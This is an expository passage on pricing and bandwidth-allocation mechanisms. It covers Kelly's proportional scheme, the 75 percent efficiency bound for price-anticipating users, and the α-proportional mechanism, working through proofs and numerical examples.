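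A similar function of the prices works for the dual algorithm: the sum of the terms wᵣ log λᵣ minus the areas under the qⱼ curves up to the current prices. Its slope with respect to μⱼ is yⱼ − qⱼ(μⱼ), the same gap that moves the price, so this function also rises until the gaps are zero. Both algorithms end at the same rates and prices. In Low and Lapsley's version with hard capacities, the rates are still unique, but the prices may not be. For example, if two links have equal capacity and carry the same traffic, the rates depend only on the sum of their prices.

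The proof also covers users who revise their bids as the rates change. Suppose each price-taking user continuously sets wᵣ = xᵣU′ᵣ(xᵣ), the current rate times the marginal value at that rate. Then the user's true value Uᵣ(xᵣ) replaces wᵣ log xᵣ in the Lyapunov function, and the rates converge to the allocation that maximises total value minus the cost of congestion.

That allocation is slightly inefficient for a link with a fixed capacity, because the price rises before the link is full and leaves some of it unused. Suppose the operator of the example link sets the price at (y/0.95)¹⁰, which is low when the link is lightly loaded and rises steeply near a load of 0.95. The two users then settle at a total rate of 0.963 and a price of 1.140. They still split this rate four to one, and welfare is 2.194, about 2 percent below the maximum. A steeper price curve closer to capacity would reduce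 the loss.

These proofs assume that senders and routers learn of changes instantly, in which case any positive values of κᵣ and κⱼ work. In a real network, a mark takes time to reach the sender, and the sender's response takes time to reach the link. Kelly's 2003 paper explains that strong reactions combined with long delays can make the rates unstable. A sender that is still reacting to an old price overshoots, much as the two users did when their bids swung the price between 0.5 and 2.5. Senders with long round trips therefore have to adjust more gently, which also makes them slower to use capacity that becomes free.

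## How much is lost when users anticipate their effect on the price?

On the example link, price-taking users bid 0.894 and 0.224 and share the capacity efficiently. But if user 2 keeps bidding 0.224, user 1's best bid is only 0.317. This lower bid cuts user 1's rate from 0.8 to 0.586, so user 1 loses 0.258 in value but pays 0.577 less. Its payoff rises from 0.894 to about 1.21.

User 2 then has a reason to change its own bid, which gives user 1 a reason to change again. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that on a single link with at least two such price-anticipating users, welfare at the Nash equilibrium is at least 75 percent of the greatest possible.

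### What extra money buys

A price-taking user who faces a unit price λ expects an extra unit of money to buy 1/λ units of rate. But the extra money also raises the price, so the rest of the user's bid buys less than before. Let W be the sum of all bids, so that λ = W/C and user r's rate is xᵣ = Cwᵣ/W. If the other bids stay fixed, the rate rises with the user's own bid at the speed

C(W − wᵣ)/W² = (1 − xᵣ/C)/λ.

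User r should keep raising its bid as long as the extra rate is worth more than the extra money. At a Nash equilibrium, therefore,

U′ᵣ(xᵣ)(1 − xᵣ/C) = λ if xᵣ > 0, and U′ᵣ(0) ≤ λ if xᵣ = 0.

Without the factor 1 − xᵣ/C, this would be the condition for an efficient allocation. A user with 1 percent of the link has a factor of 0.99 and bids almost like a price taker. A user with 80 percent has a factor of 0.2, so it would keep that share only if its last bit of bandwidth were worth five times the price. All users pay the same price per unit, but an additional unit costs a large user more because buying it raises the price of the many units it already has. Large users therefore reduce their bids more than small ones.

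If all users are identical, they lower their bids by the same amount, so the allocation stays efficient and only the price falls. With R users who each value bandwidth at 1 per unit, the price is 1 − 1/R instead of 1, so two such users pay half what price takers would pay.

### The two-user example

With valuation functions 2√x and √x, the equilibrium condition is

(1 − x₁)/√x₁ = (1 − x₂)/(2√x₂).

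Since x₁ + x₂ = 1, this simplifies to x₁/x₂ = 2^(2/3), or about 1.587. User 1 gets 0.614 of the link and user 2 gets 0.386, at a price of 0.493. User 1's marginal value is 1.277 and user 2's is 0.804, so moving some bandwidth from user 2 to user 1 would raise welfare. User 1 does not buy more because additional bandwidth would cost 0.493/0.386 = 1.277 per unit, which equals its marginal value.

| | Kelly, price-taking | Kelly, price-anticipating | VCG |
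|---|---|---|---|
| User 1's rate | 0.8 | 0.614 | 0.8 |
| User 2's rate | 0.2 | 0.386 | 0.2 |
| Total payments | 1.118 | 0.493 | 0.764 |
| User 1's payoff | 0.894 | 1.264 | 1.236 |
| User 2's payoff | 0.224 | 0.431 | 0.236 |
| Welfare | 2.236 | 2.188 | 2.236 |

The efficiency ratio is 2.188/2.236, or 0.979. Welfare falls by about 2 percent, but the operator's revenue falls by 56 percent, and both users are better off than under VCG.

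Johari (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, proves that when users anticipate their effect on the price, the equilibrium price, and therefore revenue, is always lower than when they take prices as given. For example, if one user values bandwidth at 1 per unit and the only other user values it at 0.01, the price falls from 1 to about 0.0099. For linear valuations, Johari shows that revenue is at least half of what a second-price auction of the whole link would raise, but in this example that auction would raise only 0.01 per unit. Despite the lower price, some users can end up with a lower payoff than if everyone had taken prices as given.

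An operator might understate its capacity to try to raise revenue. With linear valuations this never helps, because the users' shares and the price stay the same and revenue shrinks in proportion to the advertised capacity. In the two-user example, revenue also falls, in proportion to the square root of capacity. But understating capacity can raise revenue when users need only a limited amount. Suppose two users each value bandwidth at 1 per unit up to a rate of 0.3 and at almost nothing beyond that. They would pay almost nothing for a link of capacity 1, but a total of 0.295 if the operator offered only 0.59.

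### Why there is only one equilibrium

Define a modified valuation function for each user:

Vᵣ(x) = (1 − x/C)Uᵣ(x) + Aᵣ(x)/C,

where Aᵣ(x) is the area under Uᵣ from 0 to x. When we differentiate this, the two terms containing Uᵣ itself cancel, and the slope is U′ᵣ(x)(1 − x/C). That is the left-hand side of the equilibrium condition. So the equilibrium rates are the ones that would be efficient if the users' valuation functions were V₁, …, V_R.

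The slope of Vᵣ falls strictly as x rises, even if Uᵣ is a straight line, so the sum of the modified functions has only one maximum. The rates at this maximum determine the price, and the rates and the price determine the bids. Bruce Hajek and G. Gopalakrishnan established this result in 2002, and Johari and Tsitsiklis give a full proof. In the two-user example, modified welfare is 1.788 at the equilibrium split and 1.729 at the efficient one.

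The result holds only with at least two users. A lone user gets the whole link for any positive bid and nothing for a bid of zero, so it can always do better with a smaller positive bid, and no bid is optimal.

The modified functions also give a quick proof that total value at the equilibrium is at least half of the greatest possible. Vᵣ(x) is a weighted average of the user's value at x and its average value over all rates from 0 to x. The second quantity cannot exceed the first, and for a concave function that starts at zero or above, it is at least half of the first. So Vᵣ always lies between half of Uᵣ and Uᵣ. Total value at the equilibrium is therefore at least modified welfare there, which is at least modified welfare at the efficient allocation, which is at least half of the greatest possible total value.

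A user can check whether its bid is a best reply using only the price, its own rate and the link's capacity, without knowing anyone else's valuation function. But the uniqueness proof does not show that users who keep adjusting their bids will reach the equilibrium, because changes in modified welfare do not correspond to the gains of the user who changes its bid.

### The proof of the 75 percent bound

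Besides the usual assumptions about valuation functions, the proof requires that no user has a negative value for receiving nothing.

Johari and Tsitsiklis first replace each user's valuation function with a linear one. If user r has marginal value aᵣ at its equilibrium rate xᵣ, they replace Uᵣ(x) with aᵣx. The equilibrium stays the same because the equilibrium condition depends on the valuation function only through its slope at xᵣ.

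Replacing each Uᵣ with a straight line through the origin, whose slope aᵣ is the slope of Uᵣ at xᵣ, can only lower the efficiency ratio. The tangent to Uᵣ at xᵣ never falls below the function and meets the vertical axis at a height kᵣ that is not negative. If K is the sum of these heights, equilibrium welfare is K + a₁x₁ + … + a_R x_R, and the greatest possible welfare is at most K plus C times the largest slope. Equilibrium welfare divided by this bound is at most 1, so removing K from both, as the straight lines do, can only lower the fraction. In the two-user example, the slopes are 1.277 and 0.804, and the ratio drops from 0.979 to 0.857.

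It is therefore enough to consider linear valuations. Choose the units so that the link has capacity 1 and the highest value, which belongs to user 1, is 1 per unit. The efficient allocation gives user 1 the whole link, for a welfare of 1. At the equilibrium user 1 gets some rate x, and its equilibrium condition makes the price 1 − x. Every other user who receives bandwidth must value it at more than the price. The remaining 1 − x of the link is therefore worth at least (1 − x) per unit, and welfare is at least

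x + (1 − x)² = 1 − x + x².

This expression is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

No better guarantee is possible, because welfare in some cases comes as close to 3/4 of the maximum as we like. Suppose one user values bandwidth at 1 per unit and a great many others value it at about 1/2. Each of the others has such a small share that it barely lowers its bid to influence the price, so together they keep the price at about 1/2. User 1 stops at half of the link, where more bandwidth would cost it 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 per unit. Welfare is about 1/2 from user 1 plus 1/4 from everyone else, or 3/4 in total, compared with 1 if user 1 had the whole link.

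With fewer users the worst case is milder, because the small users hold back as well:

| Users | Others' value per unit | User 1's rate | Worst efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.707 | 0.828 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.633 | 0.798 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 0.763 |
| 100 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.751 |

The guarantee of 75 percent corresponds to a price of anarchy of 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos had found the same number for networks in which each driver or packet takes the fastest route and the delay on every link is a linear function of its traffic. Johari and Tsitsiklis leave open whether the two results are connected.

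### When the loss is small

Welfare falls by a quarter only if one user values bandwidth more than anyone else does, that user's marginal value doesn't fall as it gets more, and the other users are numerous and value bandwidth about half as much. If the first user values bandwidth at 1 per unit and many tiny users value it at v, the ratio of actual to maximum welfare is 1 − v + v², which is 0.91 both when v is 0.9 and when v is 0.1. The loss is small when v is 0.9 because the users who take most of the link from the first user value it almost as much, and small when v is 0.1 because they take only a tenth of the link.

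Adding a second user like the first also greatly reduces the loss. If two users value bandwidth at 1 per unit and the crowd values it at 1/2, the two users each take half the link and the crowd gets nothing, which is efficient. If m users share the highest value and each gets x, the lower bound on welfare becomes 1 − x + mx². Its minimum is 1 − 1/(4m), so the loss is at most 12.5 percent with two such users and 2.5 percent with ten.

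The operator can also calculate a guarantee from the shares it observes. In the proof, user 1 has the largest share of the link and the highest marginal value, so the ratio is at least 1 − s + s², where s is the largest share at equilibrium. If nobody has more than 5 percent of the link, the loss is below 5 percent, whatever the valuation functions are. When users have diminishing returns, the actual ratio can be well above this bound. In the two-user example, the bound is 0.763 and the actual ratio is 0.979.

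Johari proves that the loss vanishes as users join, provided that every user's equilibrium share shrinks to zero and marginal values stay below some fixed limit. A large number of users is not enough by itself, since the worst case has infinitely many. The two-user example shows the same effect when scaled up to ten users of each type on a link ten times as large. Each large user then gets 0.780 and each small one 0.220. The efficiency ratio is 0.9997, and revenue is 10.44, compared with 11.18 from price takers and 10.98 under VCG.

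### Separate bids for each link

In Johari and Tsitsiklis's network model, each user bids separately for every link it wants to use. Each link divides its capacity in proportion to the bids it receives, and a user with a fixed route can send at the lowest of the rates it has bought along it. Users with several routes can combine them.

An equilibrium may not exist when a link has spare capacity. Suppose every user needs the same two links, and the second has more capacity than the first. If anyone pays for the second link, the mechanism allocates all of its capacity, so at least one user gets more there than it can use and would rather bid less. If nobody pays for it, nobody gets any of its capacity, and that isn't an equilibrium either. Johari and Tsitsiklis solve this by letting users also request a rate, which they get for free if nobody has paid for the link and the requests fit within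 its capacity. An equilibrium then always exists, but they prove uniqueness only for networks with equal capacities and fixed routes.

Equilibrium welfare is still at least 75 percent of the maximum. The proof again replaces each user's valuation with a linear one, this time a function of the user's rates on the various links. Each link's rate then has its own value per unit, so a user can bid for each link separately. The network can therefore be treated as a set of separate links with linear valuations, and the single-link bound applies to each. The replacement needs some care because the original function has a kink. When a user holds equal rates on two links, more of one is worthless without more of the other.

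The earlier network of two links in a row, where the long-route user has value 2√x and each local user has value √x, does better than the bound. When users bid separately for each link they use, everyone gets the efficient rate of 0.5, and the price on each link is 0.354, half the shadow price.

The drawback is that users have to know which links they use and the price of each. A user whose route crosses 12 links has to choose 12 bids, rather than the single bid in Kelly's original proposal.

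### One bid for the whole route

Under the original proposal, each user submits one bid for a whole route, and the operator decides how much of the payment goes to each link. Johari shows that if we add up each user's link bids at an equilibrium and feed the totals into Kelly's rule, every paying user gets the same rate as with link bids. But when a user changes a route bid, the operator moves other users' money between links in response, whereas with link bids their payments on each link stay the same.

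On the two links in a row, if the local user on the first link raises its bid, the operator reduces the long-route user's rate, which frees capacity on both links. The local user on the second link then gets more bandwidth without paying for it. Each local user would like the other to do the bidding, so both bid too little. At equilibrium the two together pay 0.191, exactly what user 2 alone pays on the single link. The long-route user gets 0.614 instead of the efficient 0.5, and the efficiency ratio is 0.993.

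With more links, this free-riding can destroy almost all of the welfare. Yang and Hajek's example is again the row of L links of capacity 1, where each local user values rate x at x and the long-route user values it at γx, with γ less than L. The efficient allocation gives the long-route user nothing and has a welfare of L.

Let x be the long-route user's rate and T the sum of all the bids. Because all the links have equal capacity, Kelly's rule gives the long-route user a rate equal to its bid divided by T, and every local user gets the rest of its own link. The long-route user's best bid satisfies γ(1 − x) = T, and a local user's satisfies x = T. Together these give x = γ/(γ + 1). Welfare is γx + L(1 − x), and dividing by L gives an efficiency ratio of

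(γ² + L)/(L(γ + 1)).

With γ = 10 and L = 100, the ratio is 2/11, or about 0.18, and the long-route user takes 91 percent of every link. If one local user then bid 0.001 more, all 100 local users' rates would rise by 0.001 and the long-route user would lose bandwidth worth 0.01, so welfare would rise by 0.09. But the user who raised its bid would only break even, because its own extra bandwidth is worth just the 0.001 it pays. The other 99 local users would get almost all of the benefit. If L = γ², the ratio is 2/(γ + 1), which approaches zero as γ grows, so no positive fraction of the optimal welfare can be guaranteed.

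Separate link bids rescue this network:

| γ = 10, L = 100 | One bid per route | One bid per link |
|---|---|---|
| Long-route user's rate | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Each local user's rate | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Long-route user's total payment | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Local users' total payment | 0.083 | 8.26 |
| Efficiency ratio | 0.18 | 0.92 |

The long-route user pays the same amount in both cases. The local users pay a hundred times as much when they bid per link, because each has to compete for its own link.

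With route bids, the game may also have no equilibrium. In Yang and Hajek's example, two links in a row have capacities of 5 and 8. The long-route user and the local user on the larger link each value bandwidth at 1 per unit, and the local user on the smaller link values it at 1/8. A local user who bids nothing still gets whatever capacity the long-route user leaves unused.

Only one set of bids leaves no user able to gain from a small change in their own bid: 2 from the long-route user, 2 from the local user on the larger link and 0 from the other local user. The long-route user and the local user on the larger link then get 4 units each, and this local user has a payoff of 2. If this local user stops bidding, the long-route user expands only to 5 units, because the smaller link is then full. The local user gets the remaining 3 units on the larger link for free, which raises their payoff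 to 3.

This is not an equilibrium either, since the long-route user, now the only bidder, would cut its bid to almost nothing, and the local user would then gain by bidding again. This happens because the local user's payoff has two peaks. As its bid rises from 0 to 1.2, its payoff falls from 3 to 1.8, because the smaller link limits the long-route user and the local user's higher bid wins no extra bandwidth. Above 1.2, a higher bid does win more bandwidth, and the payoff rises to 2 at a bid of 2. If users bid separately for each link, the same network has an equilibrium in which the long-route user gets about 3.39 and the efficiency ratio is 0.95.

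### Links that can carry more at a cost

The algorithms of Kelly and his co-authors replace each link's fixed capacity with a price that rises with its load. In a 2005 paper with Shie Mannor, Johari and Tsitsiklis ask how much is lost on such links when users anticipate their effect on the price. The price p(y) is the marginal cost, in money or congestion, of carrying the total load y. They assume that it starts at zero, keeps rising and is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. The operator chooses the load at which the price times the load equals the sum of the bids, and divides that load among users in proportion to their bids. On these links, they measure success by surplus, which is the users' total value minus the cost of carrying their traffic.

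A user holds back less on such a link, because part of its extra money goes into expanding the supply instead of raising the price. For example, if the price equals the load, a user with 80 percent of the traffic has a factor of 0.6 in its equilibrium condition, compared with 0.2 on a link of fixed capacity.

Yet the guarantee is weaker, with surplus at an equilibrium at least 4√2 − 5 of the maximum, or about 66 percent. In the worst case, the price rises in a straight line to 0.586 at a load of 1 and then almost vertically. One user values bandwidth at 1 per unit, and many small users value it at about 0.586. At equilibrium, the large user gets 0.414 units and the small users share the other 0.586, for a total value of 0.757 out of a possible 1 at that load. That loss is close to the one on a fixed link. But carrying the traffic costs 0.293 at both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the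 surplus is 0.464 out of a possible 0.707.

The guarantee is better for smoother price curves. If the price is proportional to a power of the load, the guarantee is 74.1 percent when the power is 1 and 74.8 percent when it is 10. It approaches 75 percent as the power grows and the curve becomes more like a fixed capacity. The equilibrium is also unique for powers like these. On networks, the 66 percent bound holds as long as users bid separately for each link.

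### Asking for a rate instead of naming a sum

*A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2006) proposes a mechanism meant to avoid the separate bids. Each user states the rate it wants on each of its routes and receives that rate. Each link charges a price equal to the marginal cost of its total load, and the user pays its rate times the sum of the prices along the route. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Cournot's model of firms that choose quantities. If users take prices as given, the outcome is again efficient.

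A price-anticipating user who asks for one more unit pays p(y) for it and also raises the price of the x units it already has. Its equilibrium condition is therefore

U′(x) = p(y) + x p′(y),

where p′(y) is the slope of the price curve. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that if the price is a straight-line function of the load, surplus is at least two thirds of the maximum. To see a case that reaches this limit, let the price equal the load. One user values bandwidth at 1 per unit, and a crowd of tiny users values it at 2/3. The total load is 2/3, of which the large user takes half. The value of the traffic is 1/3 + 2/9 and its cost is 2/9, so surplus is 1/3. The best possible surplus is 1/2, with the large user alone sending at a rate of 1.

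The same bound holds on any network, although users state only one rate per route. Johari and Tsitsiklis show that every equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of a game in which users choose a separate rate for each link. That second game splits into single links as before. A user needs to know only the total price of each route, not which links it crosses.

If prices need not be straight lines, the loss has no limit. Suppose the price stays near zero until the load is close to 1 and then rises almost vertically. The term x p′(y) dominates each user's decision, and users choose rates proportional to their values per unit. If one user values each unit of bandwidth at 1 and a hundred others value it at 0.1, the first user gets 1/11 of the load and the surplus is about 18 percent of the maximum. Under Kelly's mechanism on a link of capacity 1, that user would get 90 percent of the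 link, for an efficiency ratio of 0.91. Asking users for rates therefore suits links whose cost rises gently but works poorly on a link with a hard limit.

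## Can one number and one price beat 75 percent?

Kelly's mechanism guarantees 75 percent of the greatest possible welfare when users anticipate their effect on the price. An operator could keep its two attractions, one number from each user and one unit price for everyone, but use a different rule to set rates and prices. In 2009, Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that no such rule has a better guarantee if it meets certain conditions. In 2026, Caragiannis and colleagues dropped one of those conditions and found rules whose guarantees come as close to 100 percent as the operator likes.

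### Bids as demand curves

Under Kelly's mechanism, a user who bids θ gets a rate of θ/p at unit price p. The bid therefore works like a demand curve, specifying how much the user will take at every price, and the operator picks the price at which total demand equals capacity. Johari and Tsitsiklis replace θ/p with a general demand function D(p, θ). For example, if D = θ/√p, the clearing price is (total bid/capacity)². Each user still pays the common price times the rate received.

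They place three conditions on D:

- **Smooth market clearing.** D is differentiable and never negative, and exactly one price clears the market for any capacity and any set of bids that are not all zero. Smoothness rules out smuggling extra numbers into a bid.
- **Concave payoffs.** When a user anticipates its effect on the price, its payoff is a concave function of its own bid, whatever its valuation function and the other users' bids. This ensures that a bid is a best reply if no small change improves it.
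- **Expressiveness.** At any price, a user can obtain any rate by choosing a suitable bid.

Users' true valuation functions can still be any increasing concave functions. The conditions restrict only what users can submit and how the operator responds.

The theorem says that under every mechanism in this class, price-taking users reach the efficient allocation. With price-anticipating users, the worst-case efficiency ratio is at most 3/4, and only Kelly's mechanism achieves it. (Multiplying every bid by a constant counts as the same mechanism.)

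### Why the conditions force proportional shares

The theorem does not assume that users share the link in proportion to their bids. To see where this comes from, consider a user who values bandwidth at a per unit. At a fixed price p its payoff is

(a − p) D(p, θ).

Johari and Tsitsiklis let capacity and the number of users grow together until one user's effect on the price vanishes. This shows that the payoff must be concave in θ even when the price is fixed. If a is greater than p, then D must be concave in θ. If a is less than p, the factor in front is negative, so D must be convex. The same D has to work for both users, and only a straight line is both concave and convex. Expressiveness then requires the line to start at zero and slope upwards, so

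D(p, θ) = θ/B(p)

for some positive function B. Every user's bid is divided by the same B(p), so the shares are proportional to the bids. The mechanisms in the class differ only in the price they set.

Concavity also limits the price. A user who places almost no value on bandwidth has a payoff close to minus its payment, so the payment must be a convex function of the bid. A lone bidder on a link of capacity 1 gets the whole link and pays the unit price, so the price must be a convex function of the total bid. Because the price also starts from zero, a 1 percent increase in the total bid raises it by at least 1 percent.

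Let ψ be the percentage by which the price rises when the total bid rises by 1 percent. Kelly's mechanism has ψ = 1, and the rule with D = θ/√p has ψ = 2. To see why a low ψ is better, take a user with a share x of a link of capacity 1 who wants a little more, δ. With the other bids fixed, the total bid must rise by a fraction δ/(1 − x), so the price rises by a fraction ψδ/(1 − x). The user pays that increase on all x units it already has. At an equilibrium, its marginal value therefore satisfies

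U′(x) = p (1 + ψx/(1 − x)).

For a user with 80 percent of the link, one more unit costs five times the price if ψ = 1 and nine times the price if ψ = 2. A higher ψ makes large users hold back more. Kelly's mechanism has the best guarantee because it has the lowest ψ that the concavity condition allows.

Johari acknowledged in his 2004 thesis that the concavity conditions were debatable. He suggested that without them one might study equilibria in which users randomise their bids, but he also needed concavity to narrow down which mechanisms to consider.

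### The α-proportional mechanism

Caragiannis and colleagues start from surrogate valuation functions. The operator chooses a number α, greater than 0 and at most 1. Each user r reports θᵣ, and the operator acts as if the user's valuation function were

θᵣ x^(1−α)/(1 − α),

or θᵣ log x when α = 1. These are the functions behind the family of fairness rules that includes proportional fairness. The operator finds the rates that maximise the sum of the surrogates and charges everyone the resulting shadow price.

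On a link of capacity 1, every surrogate must have the same slope at the maximum, so θᵣxᵣ^(−α) equals the price λ. Each rate is then (θᵣ/λ)^(1/α), and since the rates add up to 1,

xᵣ = θᵣ^(1/α) / (θ₁^(1/α) + … + θ_R^(1/α)), and λ = (θ₁^(1/α) + … + θ_R^(1/α))^α.

User r pays λxᵣ. With α = 1, this is Kelly's mechanism. With α = 1/4, shares are proportional to the fourth powers of the reports, so a user who reports twice as much as another gets sixteen times the rate.

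In the two-user example with α = 1/4, the equilibrium reports are 0.719 and 0.595. Their fourth powers are 0.267 and 0.125, so user 1 gets 0.680 of the link and user 2 gets 0.320, at a price of 0.791. Compared with Kelly's mechanism, the efficiency ratio rises from 0.979 to 0.991. User 1's payoff falls from 1.264 to 1.111 and user 2's from 0.431 to 0.312, because the operator collects 0.791 instead of 0.493.

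Users misreport their valuations even when they could report them accurately. If α = 1/2, the surrogate is 2θ√x, which matches user 1's true valuation when θ = 1 and user 2's when θ = 0.5. Those reports would produce the efficient split. But at equilibrium the users report 0.526 and 0.391, because the operator charges the shadow price for every unit instead of the VCG payment. User 1, the larger user, understates its value more.

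### Equilibrium without concave payoffs

The mechanism is easier to analyse if we treat sᵣ = θᵣ^(1/α) as the bid. Shares are then proportional to these new bids, and the price is their total raised to the power α. A 1 percent rise in the total raises the price by about α percent, so ψ = α. The equilibrium condition is the earlier one with α in place of ψ:

U′(x) = λ (1 + αx/(1 − x)).

When α is less than 1, this breaks the concavity condition. A lone bidder would pay s^α, which is concave in the bid, so its payoff can be convex over some range. In general, a game with such payoffs may have no equilibrium.

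Each user's payoff still has a single peak here, though. As a user raises its bid against fixed rival bids, its marginal value falls or stays the same. The right-hand side of the equilibrium condition, which is the cost of one more unit, rises because both the price and the user's share rise. The payoff therefore increases until the two sides are equal and decreases after that, so a bid that satisfies the condition is a best reply, just as it would be with a concave payoff.

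It remains to show that some set of rates satisfies every user's condition at once. Caragiannis and colleagues use a potential function, which is the sum over users of the area from 0 to xᵣ under the curve

U′ᵣ(z)(1 − z)/(1 − (1 − α)z).

This curve is the user's marginal value divided by the bracket in the equilibrium condition. At the split that maximises the sum, every user with a positive rate is at the same height on its curve, and that height is the equilibrium price. A maximum always exists, so an equilibrium always exists. If the valuation functions are strictly increasing and differentiable, the sum is strictly concave and there is only one equilibrium. With α = 1, the potential function is the modified welfare used to prove the same result for Kelly's mechanism.

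### The worst-case ratio

As in the proof of the 75 percent bound, it is enough to consider linear valuations. Suppose user 1 has the highest value, 1 per unit, and receives x. The greatest possible welfare is 1. User 1's equilibrium condition gives

λ = (1 − x)/(1 − x + αx),

and every other user who receives bandwidth values it at λ or more. The welfare lost is therefore at most

L = (1 − x)(1 − λ) = αx(1 − x)/(1 − x + αx).

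The reciprocal is simpler:

1/L = 1/(αx) + 1/(1 − x).

This is smallest, and the loss largest, when (1 − x)/x = √α, or x = 1/(1 + √α). Substituting gives L = α/(1 + √α)², so the efficiency ratio is at least

1 − α/(1 + √α)² = (1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)².

With α = 1 the guarantee is 3/4, and it tends to 1 as α tends to 0.

No better guarantee is possible for a given α. Suppose one user values bandwidth at 1 per unit and a growing crowd of others value it at about 1/(1 + √α), which is about 2/3 when α = 1/4. The first user then takes 2/3 of the link and the crowd takes the rest, so welfare is 2/3 + (1/3)(2/3) = 8/9, which equals the bound.

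### Two theorems, one formula

The earlier theorem came with a formula for every mechanism in its class. Johari and Tsitsiklis state that if ψ is the largest value that a mechanism's price response can take, its worst-case efficiency ratio is

G(ψ) = (2ψ² − 3ψ√ψ + √ψ)/((ψ − 1)²√ψ)

for ψ > 1, and 3/4 for ψ = 1. This looks unlike the 2026 formula, but the two are the same. Write t for √ψ and divide the top and bottom by t:

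G = (2t³ − 3t² + 1)/(t² − 1)².

The numerator factors into (t − 1)²(2t + 1), and the denominator into (t − 1)²(t + 1)². Cancelling (t − 1)² leaves

G = (1 + 2t)/(1 + t)² = (1 + 2√ψ)/(1 + √ψ)²,

which is the guarantee of the α-proportional mechanism with ψ = α. The cancelled factor also explains why the original formula needed a separate value at ψ = 1, where it reads 0/0.

| ψ | Guarantee | User 1's rate in the example | Price in the example | Ratio in the example |
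|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.7% | 0.594 | 0.331 | 0.974 |
| 1 (Kelly) | 75.0% | 0.614 | 0.493 | 0.979 |
| 1/4 | 88.9% | 0.680 | 0.791 | 0.991 |
| 1/16 | 96.0% | 0.748 | 0.975 | 0.998 |
| 1/100 | 99.2% | 0.789 | 1.085 | 0.9999 |

The 2009 theorem covers only the first two rows, where ψ is at least 1, and Kelly's mechanism is the best in that range. The α-proportional mechanism extends the same family to ψ below 1. Its users still submit demand curves, the market still clears at a single price, and price-taking users still reach the efficient allocation. The only condition it does not satisfy is concavity, which makes equilibria easy to find but is not necessary for them to exist.

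### Why the guarantee collapses at the limit

A very small α makes the outcome sensitive to small differences between bids. With α = 0.01, shares are proportional to the hundredth powers of the reports. If user 2 in the example reports 1 percent more than its equilibrium report, its share rises from 0.211 to 0.420 and the efficiency ratio drops from 0.9999 to 0.971. Under Kelly's mechanism, the same 1 percent increase would move user 2's share from 0.386 to 0.389. The guarantee applies to exact equilibria, so an operator whose users bid imprecisely may do better with a moderate α.

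As α approaches 0, the mechanism approaches a first-price auction, in which the price is the highest bid and the users who made that bid share the link equally. Caragiannis and colleagues find that the price of anarchy in the auction itself can be as high as n/2, where n is the number of users, even though the mechanism's efficiency guarantee tends to 100 percent as α approaches 0.

In their example, each of n users values bandwidth at n per unit up to a rate of 1/n and has no use for more. Sharing the link equally gives a welfare of n. If two users bid 1 and the rest bid 0, the two winners get half the link each and welfare is 2. This is an equilibrium if every winner pays its whole bid, because winning is worth 1 and costs 1. It is not an equilibrium under the α-proportional mechanism, where the bid is a price per unit, because a third user could bid 1, get a third of the link for 1/3 and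 gain 2/3.

The auction can be just as wasteful with a price per unit. Suppose two users value bandwidth at 1 per unit, and each of the other n − 2 users needs only a tiny share of the link, which it values at 1/3. If the two large users bid 1 and the others bid 0, no user can gain by changing its bid. A small user who matched the bid of 1 would get a third of the link and pay 1/3, which is all the bandwidth is worth to it, and outbidding the large users would cost more than 1. Welfare is 1, while serving everyone would give almost 1 + (n − 2)/3. With 11 users, the efficiency ratio is about 1/4, and it tends to zero as n grows.

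The auction shuts out the small users because each user either gets an equal share with the other top bidders or gets nothing. For any positive α, a small user can buy the small share it needs at roughly the going price per unit, so the bad equilibrium disappears. But its report has to be very precise. With α = 0.01, reporting 93.3 percent of the price buys a thousandth of the link, and reporting 98 percent buys 13 percent.

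### Revenue compared with VCG

When all valuations are linear, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the α-proportional mechanism raises at least 1/(1 + α) of what VCG would raise. In that case VCG charges the highest-value user the second-highest value per unit, v₂, for the whole link. The user with that value has a share x₂ of at most half under the α-proportional mechanism, so its equilibrium condition gives

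v₂ = λ(1 + αx₂/(1 − x₂)) ≤ λ(1 + α).

Two users who each value bandwidth at 1 per unit reach this limit. VCG collects 1 from them, Kelly's mechanism collects 0.5, and the α-proportional mechanism with α = 1/4 collects 0.8.

The same bound holds for two users with any concave valuation functions. For n users with identical functions, it improves to (n − 1)/(n − 1 + α), which is about 97 percent for ten users and α = 1/4. For three or more users whose functions differ, the published bound depends on their shares and can be weak when there are many users. But the bound of 1/(1 + α) still holds for any number of users if none has more than half of the link at the α-proportional equilibrium. In that case, the highest marginal value at the equilibrium is at most λ(1 + α). The shadow price at the efficient allocation is no higher than that marginal value, and VCG never charges more per unit than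 the shadow price.

These are lower bounds, and the mechanism can raise more revenue than VCG. In the two-user example with α = 1/4, it raises 0.791, compared with 0.764 under VCG. But a guarantee relative to VCG is worth little when VCG raises little revenue, as it does when only one user has much use for the link.

### An earlier rule for two users

Caragiannis and colleagues describe their mechanism as the first to get arbitrarily close to full efficiency while charging every user the same price per unit. This appears to be right for more than two users, but Johari had already found such a mechanism for two users.

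In his mechanism, users 1 and 2 submit numbers θ₁ and θ₂. User 1 pays θ₁ − γθ₂ and user 2 pays θ₂ − γθ₁, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1, and a user whose payment would be negative pays nothing. The users share the link in proportion to their payments, so they pay the same unit price. If user 1 raises its number by 1, its payment rises by 1 but user 2's falls by γ. Total payments, and therefore the price, rise by only 1 − γ, so user 1 has less reason to keep its number low.

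With γ = 1/2 in the two-user example, the users submit the numbers 0.880 and 0.673, pay 0.544 and 0.233, and receive 0.700 and 0.300 of the link. The efficiency ratio is 0.993, and it tends to 1 as γ tends to 1. The mechanism falls outside the 2009 class because user 1's demand at a given price depends on both users' numbers. The proof relies on having only two users, and Johari left open whether the idea extends to more.

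### When users pay what they bid

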